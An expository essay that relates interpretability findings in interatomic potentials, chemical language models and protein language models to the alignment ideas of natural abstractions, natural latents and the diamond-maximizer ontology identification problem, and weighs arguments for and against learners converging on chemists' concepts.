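# What molecular and protein models show about natural abstractions and ontology identification

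## The diamond problem, molecular models and the tools for reading them

Chemists and biologists train neural networks to predict how atoms, molecules and proteins behave. Researchers have found quantities inside these networks that partly match familiar scientific concepts, such as the electric charge on an atom or the presence of a particular chemical group, even where nobody supplied the concept during training. These matches matter outside chemistry because they bear on two ideas from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world has summaries useful to almost any learner, so that different learners, including people, arrive at roughly the same concepts. Ontology identification concerns a model's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. The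 problem is to find what in a learned model corresponds to the thing a goal refers to, and to still be able to find it when the model changes.

### The diamond maximizer

The standard example of ontology identification comes from chemistry. In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI alignment researcher Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of specifying a program that, given vast computing power, would create about as much diamond as is physically possible. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound (bound by shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. Yudkowsky chose diamond because its definition is precise, so a failure to specify the goal can't be blamed on the complexity of human values. He argued that the problem is still extremely hard.

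Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a website Yudkowsky started to explain such questions, gives two reasons. The designers may know exactly what diamond is but not how the system represents it. They may also be wrong about what the world is ultimately made of.

If the designers had written the world model by hand, they could specify the diamond goal in a short program. In Arbital's example, the model represents every carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it, and the program counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. A learned model has no such labels, because a training procedure filled in its numbers. The designers know beforehand only what the inputs and outputs mean, such as the predicted pixels of a webcam, and a goal written over pixels rewards pictures of diamonds. A companion tutorial,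 *ontology identification*, considers holding graphite and diamond up to the camera and noting which parts of the model respond. That might work until the system revises its representation to save computation, after which the designers would again not know which parts represent carbon.

A thought experiment illustrates the other difficulty. Designers who understand atoms but have never heard of nuclei build an agent that can only consider hypotheses made of classical atoms. The agent then receives experimental data that point to nuclear and quantum physics. A person would conclude that carbon atoms had been six-proton nuclei all along, and carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it. The agent can't do this because it has no hypothesis containing nuclei, so it settles on the simplest classical hypothesis that fits the data, which is that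 an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It now tries to maximize diamond in the imagined world outside that computer, and what it would do to the real world is unclear.

Rebinding also requires choices that the old goal did not settle. Carbon-14 has six protons, like ordinary carbon, and two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition includes it, but designers who did not know about neutrons could not have written the clause that includes it.

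De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already described this kind of failure and tried to repair it in a toy case. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits de Blanc with the first definition of the problem. In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four locations, and then learns that it has five. De Blanc looks for a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one, so that the old utility function U can be applied to new states as U∘φ. A search adjusts φ and a map in the other direction until the two models, translated by these maps, give nearly the same predictions about movement and observation. In the best of ten runs, φ sent the new right-hand end to the old one with near certainty, so the agent kept its original goal. The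 middle location had no counterpart, and φ split it about evenly between two old ones. The method needs both models written out as tables of states and transitions, which a trained network does not supply, and de Blanc calls it ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies.

A commenter on the Arbital page argues that the difficulty is an artifact of the toy example, which tempts people to specify diamond by hand. The commenter suggests that whatever process first taught a system what a word refers to could continue to do so as the system's physics changed. This reply assumes that learned concepts exist in the system and stay stable when its model is revised, which can be investigated. According to the Arbital page itself, the representation problem should arise well before any new physics, because the system is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamond first.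 Changes of representation like this can already be tested in existing networks.

### Three kinds of molecular model

An interatomic potential, in the sense used here, is a neural network that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026), in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, describe the usual training data as energies, forces and stresses from quantum-mechanical calculations, which the network learns to imitate at much lower cost. The MACE design is a good example, and Kovács, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *MACE-OFF*, set out its steps for organic molecules. Each atom starts with an embedding, a list of numbers, that depends only on its chemical element. The network links the atom to every other atom within a cutoff distance, between 4.5 and 6 ångströms depending on the version. Over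 two rounds, each atom's embedding takes in information from its neighbors and the directions in which they lie. The network then reads an energy from each atom and adds these up. *Machine learning interatomic potentials and orientational defects in polymers* (2026) gives the compact form:

E = Σᵢ Eᵢ  and  Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ

Here Eᵢ is the energy the network assigns to atom i, rᵢ is that atom's position, and Fᵢ is the force on it. The reference calculations determine the total energy and the forces, but not how that energy is divided among the atoms.

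The network's input already includes half of the diamond definition, since the network receives "carbon" as an atomic number. The other half, "covalently bound", does not appear anywhere, because the links join every pair of atoms in range, bonded or not. In a diamond crystal, each carbon atom has four bonded neighbors about 1.5 ångströms away, but a 5-ångström cutoff links it to more than eighty atoms. The training target also omits bond order (single, double or triple), the charge on each atom and the functional group it belongs to (a small cluster of atoms that gives different molecules similar chemical behavior).

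A chemical language model takes as input a molecule written in SMILES notation, which represents atoms and bonds as text characters. Acetic acid is CC(=O)O and acetamide is CC(=O)N, with hydrogens left implicit. In the type considered here, some of the characters are hidden during training and the network learns to fill them in. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) studies the public version of MolFormer-XL, which was trained on a tenth of the 1.1 billion molecules used for the full version. Such a network reads and predicts elements and double bonds, but it is not trained to predict the names of functional groups, three-dimensional shape, energy, or how a drug acts in the body. A molecule also has many valid spellings, since the string can start from any atom, and some chemists suspect that these networks learn little more than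 the spelling.

Protein language models apply the same exercise to proteins. The input is a chain of amino acids, each written as one of twenty letters. A network such as ESM2, a much-studied example, learns to fill in missing letters. It never receives the protein's folded shape, the sites where other molecules bind, or the boundaries of domains, which are stretches of the chain that fold or function as units. Biologists have recorded many of these features in a public database, UniProt. Kenneth and colleagues point out that small molecules have no comparable reference list of concepts, so proteins provide a better basis for comparison with human categories.

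### Probes

A probe is a simple predictor trained on a frozen network's embeddings to test whether a property can be read from them. The property might be a word's part of speech in language research, or an atom's charge in chemistry. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the use of probes in language research.

Al-Fahdi, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *In the age of big data and AI*, provide a typical case. They ran a pretrained MACE network on 5,978 crystals and saved its embedding of every atom, a vector x of 256 numbers. A separate quantum-chemical analysis supplied a charge y for the same atoms. They then fitted a linear regression,

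ŷ = w·x + b

which means choosing one weight for each of the 256 numbers, plus a constant, so that the prediction ŷ comes as close as possible to y. The fit used 80 percent of the data, and the score came from the other 20 percent. The researchers kept all crystals with the same reduced chemical formula on the same side of the split, so that the probe could not score well by meeting near-copies of atoms it had already seen. The usual score is

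R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of y. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time. For one standard definition of atomic charge, the result was 0.97.

Much of the information in an embedding comes from the input and the architecture, so a probe may be able to read a property that follows closely from element and distance even before the network is trained. The random-weight control tests for this by running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. The difference between the two scores is the part of the result due to training.

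*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe can read it, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it. A low score from a linear probe rules out only a linear readout, so the information may still be present. A high score from a very flexible probe can also mislead, because the probe may be computing the property itself from more basic information.

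### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher picks the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder starts without one. It is a second network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary, and the researcher works out afterwards what the features correspond to. In the version Kenneth and colleagues use, three equations define it:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

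x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The input x is MolFormer's embedding of one token of the SMILES string, a vector of 768 numbers. The encoder, W_enc with its offset b_enc, turns it into 3,072 scores, one for each feature in the dictionary. The TopK step keeps the 128 largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has a direction in the 768-dimensional embedding space, stored as a column of W_dec. The decoder adds up the directions of the kept features, weighted by their scores, to produce the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the loss L, the squared distance between the embedding and its reconstruction. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes the method as picking K vectors out of n and using their weighted sum to rebuild the input.

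Older designs penalized the total size of the scores instead of fixing how many could be nonzero, and someone had to tune the penalty's strength. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that, for a dictionary of a given size, TopK reconstructs better at the same sparsity than the standard design with a penalty. Neither design's loss includes any chemistry. Both favor directions that can rebuild each embedding using only a few of them, and researchers hope these directions match things a person could name.

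Checking that hope means matching features to a list of concepts. Kenneth and colleagues assembled nearly 5,000 patterns for atoms and groups of atoms, drawn partly from a standard software library and partly from structures common in their own data. They counted a feature as "on" at an atom when its score passed a threshold, and tried several thresholds. For each pairing of feature and pattern they computed F1, which combines precision (the share of atoms where the feature is on that really fit the pattern) with recall (the share of atoms fitting the pattern where the feature is on):

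F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A pairing counted if F1 reached 0.5 on one set of molecules and again on a second set.

Take the amide group, a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen and single-bonded to a nitrogen, as in acetamide. Suppose the test molecules contain 100 amide carbons, and consider three invented features:

| Feature | Atoms where it is on | Amide carbons among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
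|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| B | 250 | 100 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Feature A is a fair amide detector. Feature B is on at every carbon double-bonded to an oxygen, including those in amides, acids and esters. It still passes the test, and it would be labeled an amide feature if the list lacked the broader pattern. Feature C has no false positives, but it fails the test because it covers only one variety of amide. If it matches nothing else on the list, it stays unlabeled. Both problems occur in practice. Kenneth and colleagues found that MolFormer seems to represent amides and carboxylic acids with features for shared pieces (C=O, C–N and C–O) instead of one feature for each group, and larger dictionaries tend to break broad features into narrow ones like C, which is called feature splitting. An F1 score therefore depends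 on the list of concepts and the size of the dictionary as well as on the network.

### From a readable concept to a usable one

Neither tool shows that the network uses the information a researcher finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, says early probing studies produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks, but cautions that conclusions based on presence alone need care. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared what a probe detects with what affects the model's answers in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a general language model. The study took a probe for true and false statements and ranked sparse-autoencoder features in two ways, by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and by how strongly the model's answer responded to it. Only two features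 were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on up to 27 percent of statements. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent.

The proportions could differ in a chemical model. The equivalent experiment on an interatomic potential would be to delete the direction from which a probe reads charge and check whether the predicted forces change. Some evidence of this kind exists for chemical language models. Kenneth and colleagues cite two studies, by Cohen and colleagues and by Varadi and colleagues, in which intervening on features steered which molecules a network generated.

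The argument connecting these models to diamonds has three steps. The first is the observation that a concept such as charge or "amide" can be read from a network. The second is the claim that learners converge on human concepts. For that to be true, networks with different designs and data must learn the concept in training, and it must be the chemists' concept, not another that correlates with it on the test set. The natural abstraction hypothesis explains why such convergence might happen, and its sharpest version, the theory of natural latents, specifies which variables different learners should share. The third step is the claim that a goal can be tied to the concept through a probe, a feature or some other measure of it. A diamond maximizer would search for the arrangement of atoms that scores highest on that measure, including arrangements unlike anything in the training data, and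 the measure would have to pick out carbon atoms with four carbon neighbors in those arrangements too.

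## The case that models find chemists' concepts because the world contains them

One explanation for the matches is that chemists' concepts help any predictor, human or machine, predict how matter behaves. A network trained only on energies and forces would then have much the same reason as chemists to learn something like a chemical bond. Supporters of this view draw on three claims that are easy to confuse. The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns the world and the concepts people use for it. The universality claim concerns single features inside neural networks, and the Platonic representation hypothesis concerns the overall arrangement of their embeddings.

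### Three claims about convergence

The alignment researcher John Wentworth divided the natural abstraction hypothesis into three parts in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far from the system. For example, the rest of a circuit depends on the relation between a resistor's voltage and current, not on the positions of its molecules. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and language. Convergence is the claim that many kinds of learner find and use roughly the same summaries. If networks agreed on good summaries that no chemist had thought of, abstractability and convergence would hold but human-compatibility would fail.

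Wentworth also argues that something like abstractability must hold fairly often for science to work as it does. But a commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that this supports only a "useful abstraction hypothesis", which says that good short summaries exist. Alignment would become much easier under a "unique abstraction hypothesis", which says that there is one natural set of summaries, but the commenter thought that competing scientific schools count against it. Wentworth took a position somewhere in between when answering another comment. He said that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, so none lies arbitrarily close to another, and a rough indication is enough to pick one out. Minds need not use all of them. For example, islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow, but two people who do have one won't have slightly different versions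 of it.

Wentworth added that people can learn new facts about an abstraction without losing it. When they saw cells in wood under a microscope, they did not conclude that trees were really something else. Arbital's hypothetical designers would likewise have to keep their concept of carbon when they learned about nuclei. If carbon is a natural abstraction, the goal at least has something definite to keep referring to.

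The universality claim comes from research on image-recognition networks. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that similar features, and similar circuits connecting them, form across models and tasks. In four network designs, they had found units that respond to curved edges. They had also found unexpected units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, apparently to detect the edges of objects. They called their evidence anecdotal and noted that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies could be highly correlated but still be importantly different features. Researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" if the strongest form of universality held, but would have to study each important network separately if universality were mostly false.

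Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) later provided more systematic evidence in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They trained sparse autoencoders on a variety of vision and language models, and the sparse features often agreed more across models than the embeddings they came from. They suggest that the models share a record of which objects have which attributes, and that each model adds its own weighting, directions and some noise. Their measure compares how two sets of features group the same inputs, so it does not show that each feature in one model has a counterpart in the other. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones. If the same holds for molecular models, they should agree least on unusual arrangements of atoms.

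### The Platonic representation hypothesis since 2024

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a broader claim, that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main measure asks whether two networks regard the same inputs as similar. For each of m inputs, it takes the k inputs whose embeddings are nearest in network A, does the same in network B, and averages the overlap:

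overlap = (1/mk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

Here N_A(i) is the set of k nearest neighbors of input i in network A. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wider range of tasks shared more nearest neighbors with each other. Better language models also shared more nearest neighbors with vision models when the language models received captions and the vision models received the matching pictures.

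*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) collects several explanations for such convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. Larger networks can express more possible solutions, so two designs are more likely to share a good one. The usual training method also tends toward simple solutions. Huh and colleagues also note that networks with different inputs may never converge fully, since touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its color. Similarly, a SMILES string leaves out the three-dimensional coordinates that an interatomic potential receives.

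Later work has supported the result about neighbors more clearly than the larger claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity scores rise by chance as networks get wider, and that the best score over all pairs of layers rises as networks get deeper. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions and measuring how much similarity remained. The correction lowered the correlation between language-model ability and centered kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure that compares the full table of similarities between inputs, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

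The claim of global convergence may still hold, though. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove or reverse a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers fixed the layers in advance and followed Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, the trend kept its sign, so they consider the question open. They also examined a report that neighbor overlap collapses on much larger test sets. With the number of neighbors, k, fixed, adding inputs brings each input's nearest neighbors closer, so the test compares finer distinctions. This explains at least part of the collapse.

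Shared design can also produce agreement. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA similarity of 0.864 to each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Chance can inflate measures like CKA, so these numbers do not refute the neighbor result, but they show why comparisons between trained networks need a random-weight control. Outside language, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence of convergence, within limits set by architecture, among networks that predict how a visual scene will change.

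None of these measurements can establish the hypothesis's claim about reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading, in which networks converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data, from a stronger one, in which they recover the structure of reality itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. The modest reading is enough for the argument about chemistry, provided that what the networks share includes the concepts chemists use.

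### The argument from a gas

Wentworth draws his reason for expecting shared concepts from physics. In a simple model, a gas is a set of tiny billiard balls bouncing around a box. An observer measures their positions and speeds to a limited number of decimal places. Each collision magnifies the small errors, so the balls' positions soon depend on digits the observer never measured, and the early measurements become almost useless for predicting them.

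But collisions do not change the total energy, the number of balls or the volume of the box, so the observer can still predict these long afterwards. The observer's best strategy is to track these quantities and treat everything else as random. In *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator*, Wentworth argues that a superintelligence would make the same predictions about the gas as a human scientist, because its measurements would also have limited precision.

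The same post generalizes the argument beyond gases. If a function from a million input bits to one output bit is chosen at random from all such functions, someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits has, on average, less than a quadrillionth of a bit of information about the output. Almost all functions are this sensitive. The exceptions, whose outputs remain predictable when some inputs are missing, are the ones that different observers could all use.

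This argument applies less directly to interatomic potentials. Such a network receives exact atomic positions and predicts the forces at that moment, before chaos has erased anything. Unlike an observer of a gas, it has no need to discard microscopic detail. If it learns chemists' concepts, that is probably because a few local patterns account for most of the energy. This explanation is about compression and needs separate evidence.

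### The natural latents theorem

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a mathematical version of convergence. Two learners, Alice and Bob, model the same two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each explains them with a latent, a hidden variable that the learner chooses. Alice wants to know when she can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

The answer involves two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ:

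P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Once someone knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂. A latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy if X₁ alone is enough to recover it, and so is X₂ alone:

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Temperature is approximately a natural latent in a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same temperature in either of two well-separated regions, and given that temperature, the motions of the molecules in one region carry almost no information about those in the other.

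The central theorem is that any redundant variable is a function of any mediating variable. To prove the exact case, suppose Bob's latent Λ mediates. X₁ and X₂ are then independent for any fixed value of Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. By redundancy, both equal Λ′. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so Λ′ has exactly one value for each value of Λ and is therefore a function of Λ.

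So if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent contains all the information in it, however strangely Bob describes the world. If Bob's is natural too, each is a function of the other, and they differ only in their labels. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that only natural latents are guaranteed to be recoverable from Bob's latent whatever he chooses. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and he could equally use X₂. The guarantee must hold for both choices, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from each observable alone.

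The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. The most important is that Alice and Bob already agree on the predictive distribution, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂. The theorem describes what follows for their concepts if they make the same predictions, but it does not explain why two learners would come to do so. Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same two observables, and Bob's latent must account for the whole relationship between those observables.

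Two interatomic potentials trained to similar accuracy on the same quantum-mechanical calculations come fairly close to agreeing in this sense. An interatomic potential and a chemical language model do not, because they predict different things. This sense of agreement applies only loosely even to interatomic potentials, because they usually output a single energy for each arrangement of atoms rather than a probability distribution.

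A natural latent also has to exist, and often none does. In the exact case, some quantity must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent given that quantity. The function that recovers the natural latent from Bob's latent can also be very complicated, so the theorem guarantees that the information is there, but not that a linear probe could read it or that a sparse autoencoder would give it a single feature. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited internal bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. This claim matters most for finding concepts in networks, but they offer it as an intuition.

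The result survives when the conditions hold only approximately. Let ε_med be the number of bits of information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about Λ′, in bits, that either observable leaves on its own. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where H(Λ′ | Λ) is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times and then 1,000 times again. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median result of the first batch, heads or tails, is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. The bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

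### A crystal's element and an atom's charge

Suppose a drawer holds pure crystals, half diamond and half silicon. They have the same crystal structure but differ in element, carbon or silicon. Let X₁ be the lattice spacing, the width of the crystal's repeating unit, which is about 3.57 ångströms in diamond and 5.43 in silicon. Let X₂ be the core-electron energy, the energy needed to remove one of an atom's innermost electrons, which is about 284 electronvolts for carbon and 1,839 for silicon. Let Λ′ be the element, which carries 1 bit of information because the two elements are equally common in the drawer.

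Strain in a crystal shifts the spacing slightly, and a poorly calibrated instrument shifts the energy reading. If these errors are unrelated, neither measurement helps predict the other once the element is known, so mediation holds. Either measurement alone identifies the element, so redundancy holds as well. Bob might never have heard of carbon and might describe each crystal by its nuclear charge and the humidity on the day of the measurement. If that description accounts for the link between spacing and energy, it must contain the same bit, although the theorem doesn't prevent it from also including the humidity.

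Now make the instruments worse. Suppose each gives only a verdict of carbon or silicon and is wrong at the same rate for both, while Bob's latent still mediates perfectly (ε_med = 0):

| Error rate of each instrument | Uncertainty left by one verdict (ε_red) | Most that Bob's latent can leave uncertain (2ε_red) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 0.57 bits |
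| 11% | 0.50 bits | 1.00 bit |

At an 11 percent error rate, the bound reaches the full 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Bob's latent might still contain the element, but showing that would require another argument. Because such a moderate error rate removes the guarantee, the theorem is much more useful for clear-cut concepts than for blurry ones.

An atom's partial charge is less clear-cut. It is the net charge on the atom after a chemist divides the molecule's electrons among its atoms, which can be done in several ways. The atom's core-electron energy and the electric field just outside the molecule are two observables that depend on this charge. But the core-electron energy also depends on the charges of neighboring atoms, and the field combines contributions from every atom, so neither observable alone determines the charge, and redundancy may fail. Because the neighbors affect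 both observables, the two remain related even when the charge is known, so mediation may fail too.

To use invented numbers, suppose the charge is rounded to one of 16 equally likely levels, so that it carries 4 bits, and each measurement narrows it to 4 levels, leaving 2 bits uncertain. Then 2ε_red is 4 bits, the entire content of the variable. A coarser concept, such as the sign of the charge, might do much better, because both measurements would probably give the sodium in table salt a positive charge and the chlorine a negative one. On this view, networks should agree about the sign of a large charge well before they agree about its second decimal place.

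### Why chemistry looks favorable

Chemical reactions rearrange atoms but leave their nuclei unchanged, so the number of carbon atoms is conserved, much as energy is in the gas. The elements are also discrete, as Wentworth's argument requires. Only about ninety occur naturally, and none lies between carbon, with six protons, and nitrogen, with seven. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* contrasted trees with justice, a concept likely to depend on people's social instincts and evolutionary history, but carbon is a better example of a natural abstraction than either.

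Wentworth observes that if a single tree survived the Earth's destruction, much of its DNA sequence would predict nothing elsewhere, but when there are many similar trees, the sequence helps predict the others. Chemistry has the same kind of repetition, since carbon nuclei with the same number of neutrons are identical everywhere and the same small groups of atoms recur in a huge number of molecules. Interactions between atoms are also largely local, although electrical forces reach further. MACE's short cutoff distance would be a poor design if the energy depended mainly on distant atoms.

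Chemical bonds may be natural latents because they outlast the detailed motion of the atoms. When part of a system's state almost certainly stays fixed over a long period while the rest gets scrambled, Wentworth and Lorell expect the fixed part to be an approximate natural latent between the starting state and the later one. In a stable molecule, vibrations and collisions scramble the exact positions of the atoms within picoseconds, while the pattern of bonds can last for years. A snapshot from today and one from next week would both show that pattern and have little else in common. In a diamond at room temperature, each carbon atom inside the crystal keeps the same four neighbors, which is most of Yudkowsky's definition of diamond. The argument is weaker where bonds are breaking and forming. It also fits interatomic potentials imperfectly, because they are trained on separate arrangements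 of atoms and not to predict later arrangements from earlier ones.

The element is the cleanest natural latent in chemistry, but an interatomic potential receives it as input, so finding "carbon" inside such a network is not evidence of convergence. Bonds and functional groups are better tests because the network must infer them, though they satisfy the theorem's conditions less exactly.

### What the view predicts

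If the world supplies these concepts, several things should be true of molecular models:

- Concepts should appear without labels. A probe for bond order, for example, should do clearly better on a trained network than on the random-weight control.
- More accurate models should agree more with each other, at least about which atoms and molecules are similar, after a correction for chance.
- The concepts should survive a change of architecture, and ideally a change of training data. Otherwise the agreement might come from a shared design, or from choices people made when they assembled the data.
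- Agreement should be strongest for stable, clear-cut properties and weaker for quantities like partial charge.

Wentworth's original plan included a stricter test. A researcher would first use a detailed simulation to compute which summaries carry information to distant parts of a system, then check whether people and trained networks use those summaries. Choosing the concepts in advance would make it harder to count every match as a success. Wentworth wrote in 2021 that the tools for this test did not yet exist.

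The strongest evidence against this view would be two networks that predict the same energies equally well, including for unfamiliar molecules, but only one of which lets researchers recover the pattern of bonds, even with a flexible decoder. Either the bond pattern would not be a natural latent for what these networks predict, or their internal variables would not mediate in the way the theorem requires. In both cases the theorem would give no reason to expect the next network to contain bonds. Falling agreement between networks as accuracy rose would also count against the view, but less decisively. A missing concept is weaker evidence when a network had no use for it, as with the islanders and snow, so the test has to use a concept that the network's predictions depend on.

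## The opposing case that the concepts are built in or have no single definition

Most of those predictions could also come true because of choices people make. People choose what a molecular model receives as input, how its parts connect, which substances it is trained on and which concepts to look for in it afterwards. If any of these choices introduces chemists' concepts, finding them inside the model is weak evidence about the world. A separate objection is that, even if the models learn something, "the chemical bond" or "the charge on an atom" is not one definite thing that they could have learned.

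### Atoms and bonds in the input

An interatomic potential takes atoms as input, so it doesn't have to learn that matter consists of them. Its cutoff also builds in the chemist's assumption that nearby atoms matter most. Allegro, a rival design to MACE, also computes an energy for every linked pair of atoms. If a researcher finds something like bond energies in Allegro, they are in a part of the model that was designed to hold pair energies. Al-Fahdi and colleagues argue that such networks learn about bonding without supervision, but they concede that the architecture already implies a picture of local bonding.

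The training data also depend on a prior choice of molecular structure. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are different substances, but both consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and an oxygen. The full quantum-mechanical equation for those nine nuclei and 26 electrons is the same in both cases, so it does not single out either molecule. Quantum chemists get a definite molecule by using the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, in which they fix the nuclei in place and solve for the electrons around them. The philosopher Hendry (2016) notes in *Structure as Abstraction* that all tractable quantum calculations on molecules begin this way. The energies used to train an interatomic potential are therefore calculated for arrangements of atoms that someone has already chosen.

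Chemical language models receive even more, since SMILES strings specify double bonds as well as atoms. Most modern ways of writing molecular structure go back to diagrams that Alexander Crum Brown published in 1864 and Edward Frankland popularized, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Chemistry*. Frankland was the first to call the lines between atoms bonds. Both men warned readers that the lines did not show the atoms' positions in space.

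The choice of symbols also affects which other concepts chemists need. The six carbon–carbon bonds in benzene are equal, but chemists often draw them as alternating single and double bonds and then explain that the real molecule is a blend, or "resonance", of two such drawings. Depth-First's *Delocalization-Induced Molecular Equality* (2021) includes the argument that chemists no longer need resonance here once they agree on a new symbol, such as a circle inside the ring. If they had only a dot for one shared electron, and no line for a pair, they would need resonance to describe even ordinary bonds. SMILES marks aromatic rings like benzene by writing their atoms in lower case, so a feature that seems to detect aromatic carbon may just be detecting a lower-case c.

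People also choose the test cases and the labels. Al-Fahdi and colleagues' probing study used only non-metallic crystals, leaving out metals, where chemists' ideas about bonding are least settled. Protein language models avoid some of these problems because their input contains neither atoms nor bonds, but the UniProt database records what biologists thought worth annotating. Comparing a network's features with a list of human concepts can find only human concepts.

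### The argument from scale and measurement

Critics of the convergence hypotheses use these observations in a more general argument. They accept that networks converge, but they think the networks converge on the world as people measure it. Photographs and text both describe objects that people can see, handle and care about. A camera records the narrow band of wavelengths visible to human eyes, and a person decides where to point it. Most neural networks also share learning biases, such as a preference for simple solutions. For both reasons, the critics think we should expect vision and language models to agree.

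A supporter of convergence can answer that broader data would reduce the effect of such accidents. If one system learned from photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures together, its concepts would depend less on any one instrument. The critics reply that humans built all of these instruments according to human theories. They also doubt that concepts suited to different scales fit together into one description.

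In optics, for example, treating light as rays works well when the wavelength is tiny compared with everything else. But where many rays bunch together, as at the bright edge of a rainbow, ray theory predicts infinite brightness. The real pattern there is a set of fine fringes, a wave effect whose arrangement follows the rays. Physicists need extra concepts to describe this region where the two theories meet, and they can't get them just by letting the wavelength shrink to zero in the wave theory. If theories generally meet in this way, more data from more scales might give a learner a patchwork of concepts instead of a single set.

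The critics also object to Wentworth's main example, a gas. To define a gas's entropy, a physicist has to divide the possible positions and speeds of its particles into cells, and the physics does not determine the size of the cells. This is a fair point about entropy, but it is a weaker objection to the quantities Wentworth relies on, because energy, number of particles and volume do not depend on the cells. The critics add that temperature has no single microscopic basis, since a box full of light has a temperature but contains no molecules. This is a problem for defining temperature as molecular motion, but it matters less for convergence, which requires only that separate parts of the system carry the same information.

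If the argument is right, a model trained purely on quantum-mechanical simulations might arrive at concepts that don't match the ones people use for everyday objects. Interatomic potentials are close to such a model, since they learn from calculated energies rather than photographs or text. Many of the concepts researchers have recovered from them are familiar to chemists, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. This is only a partial test, because chemists chose the substances and fixed the nuclei.

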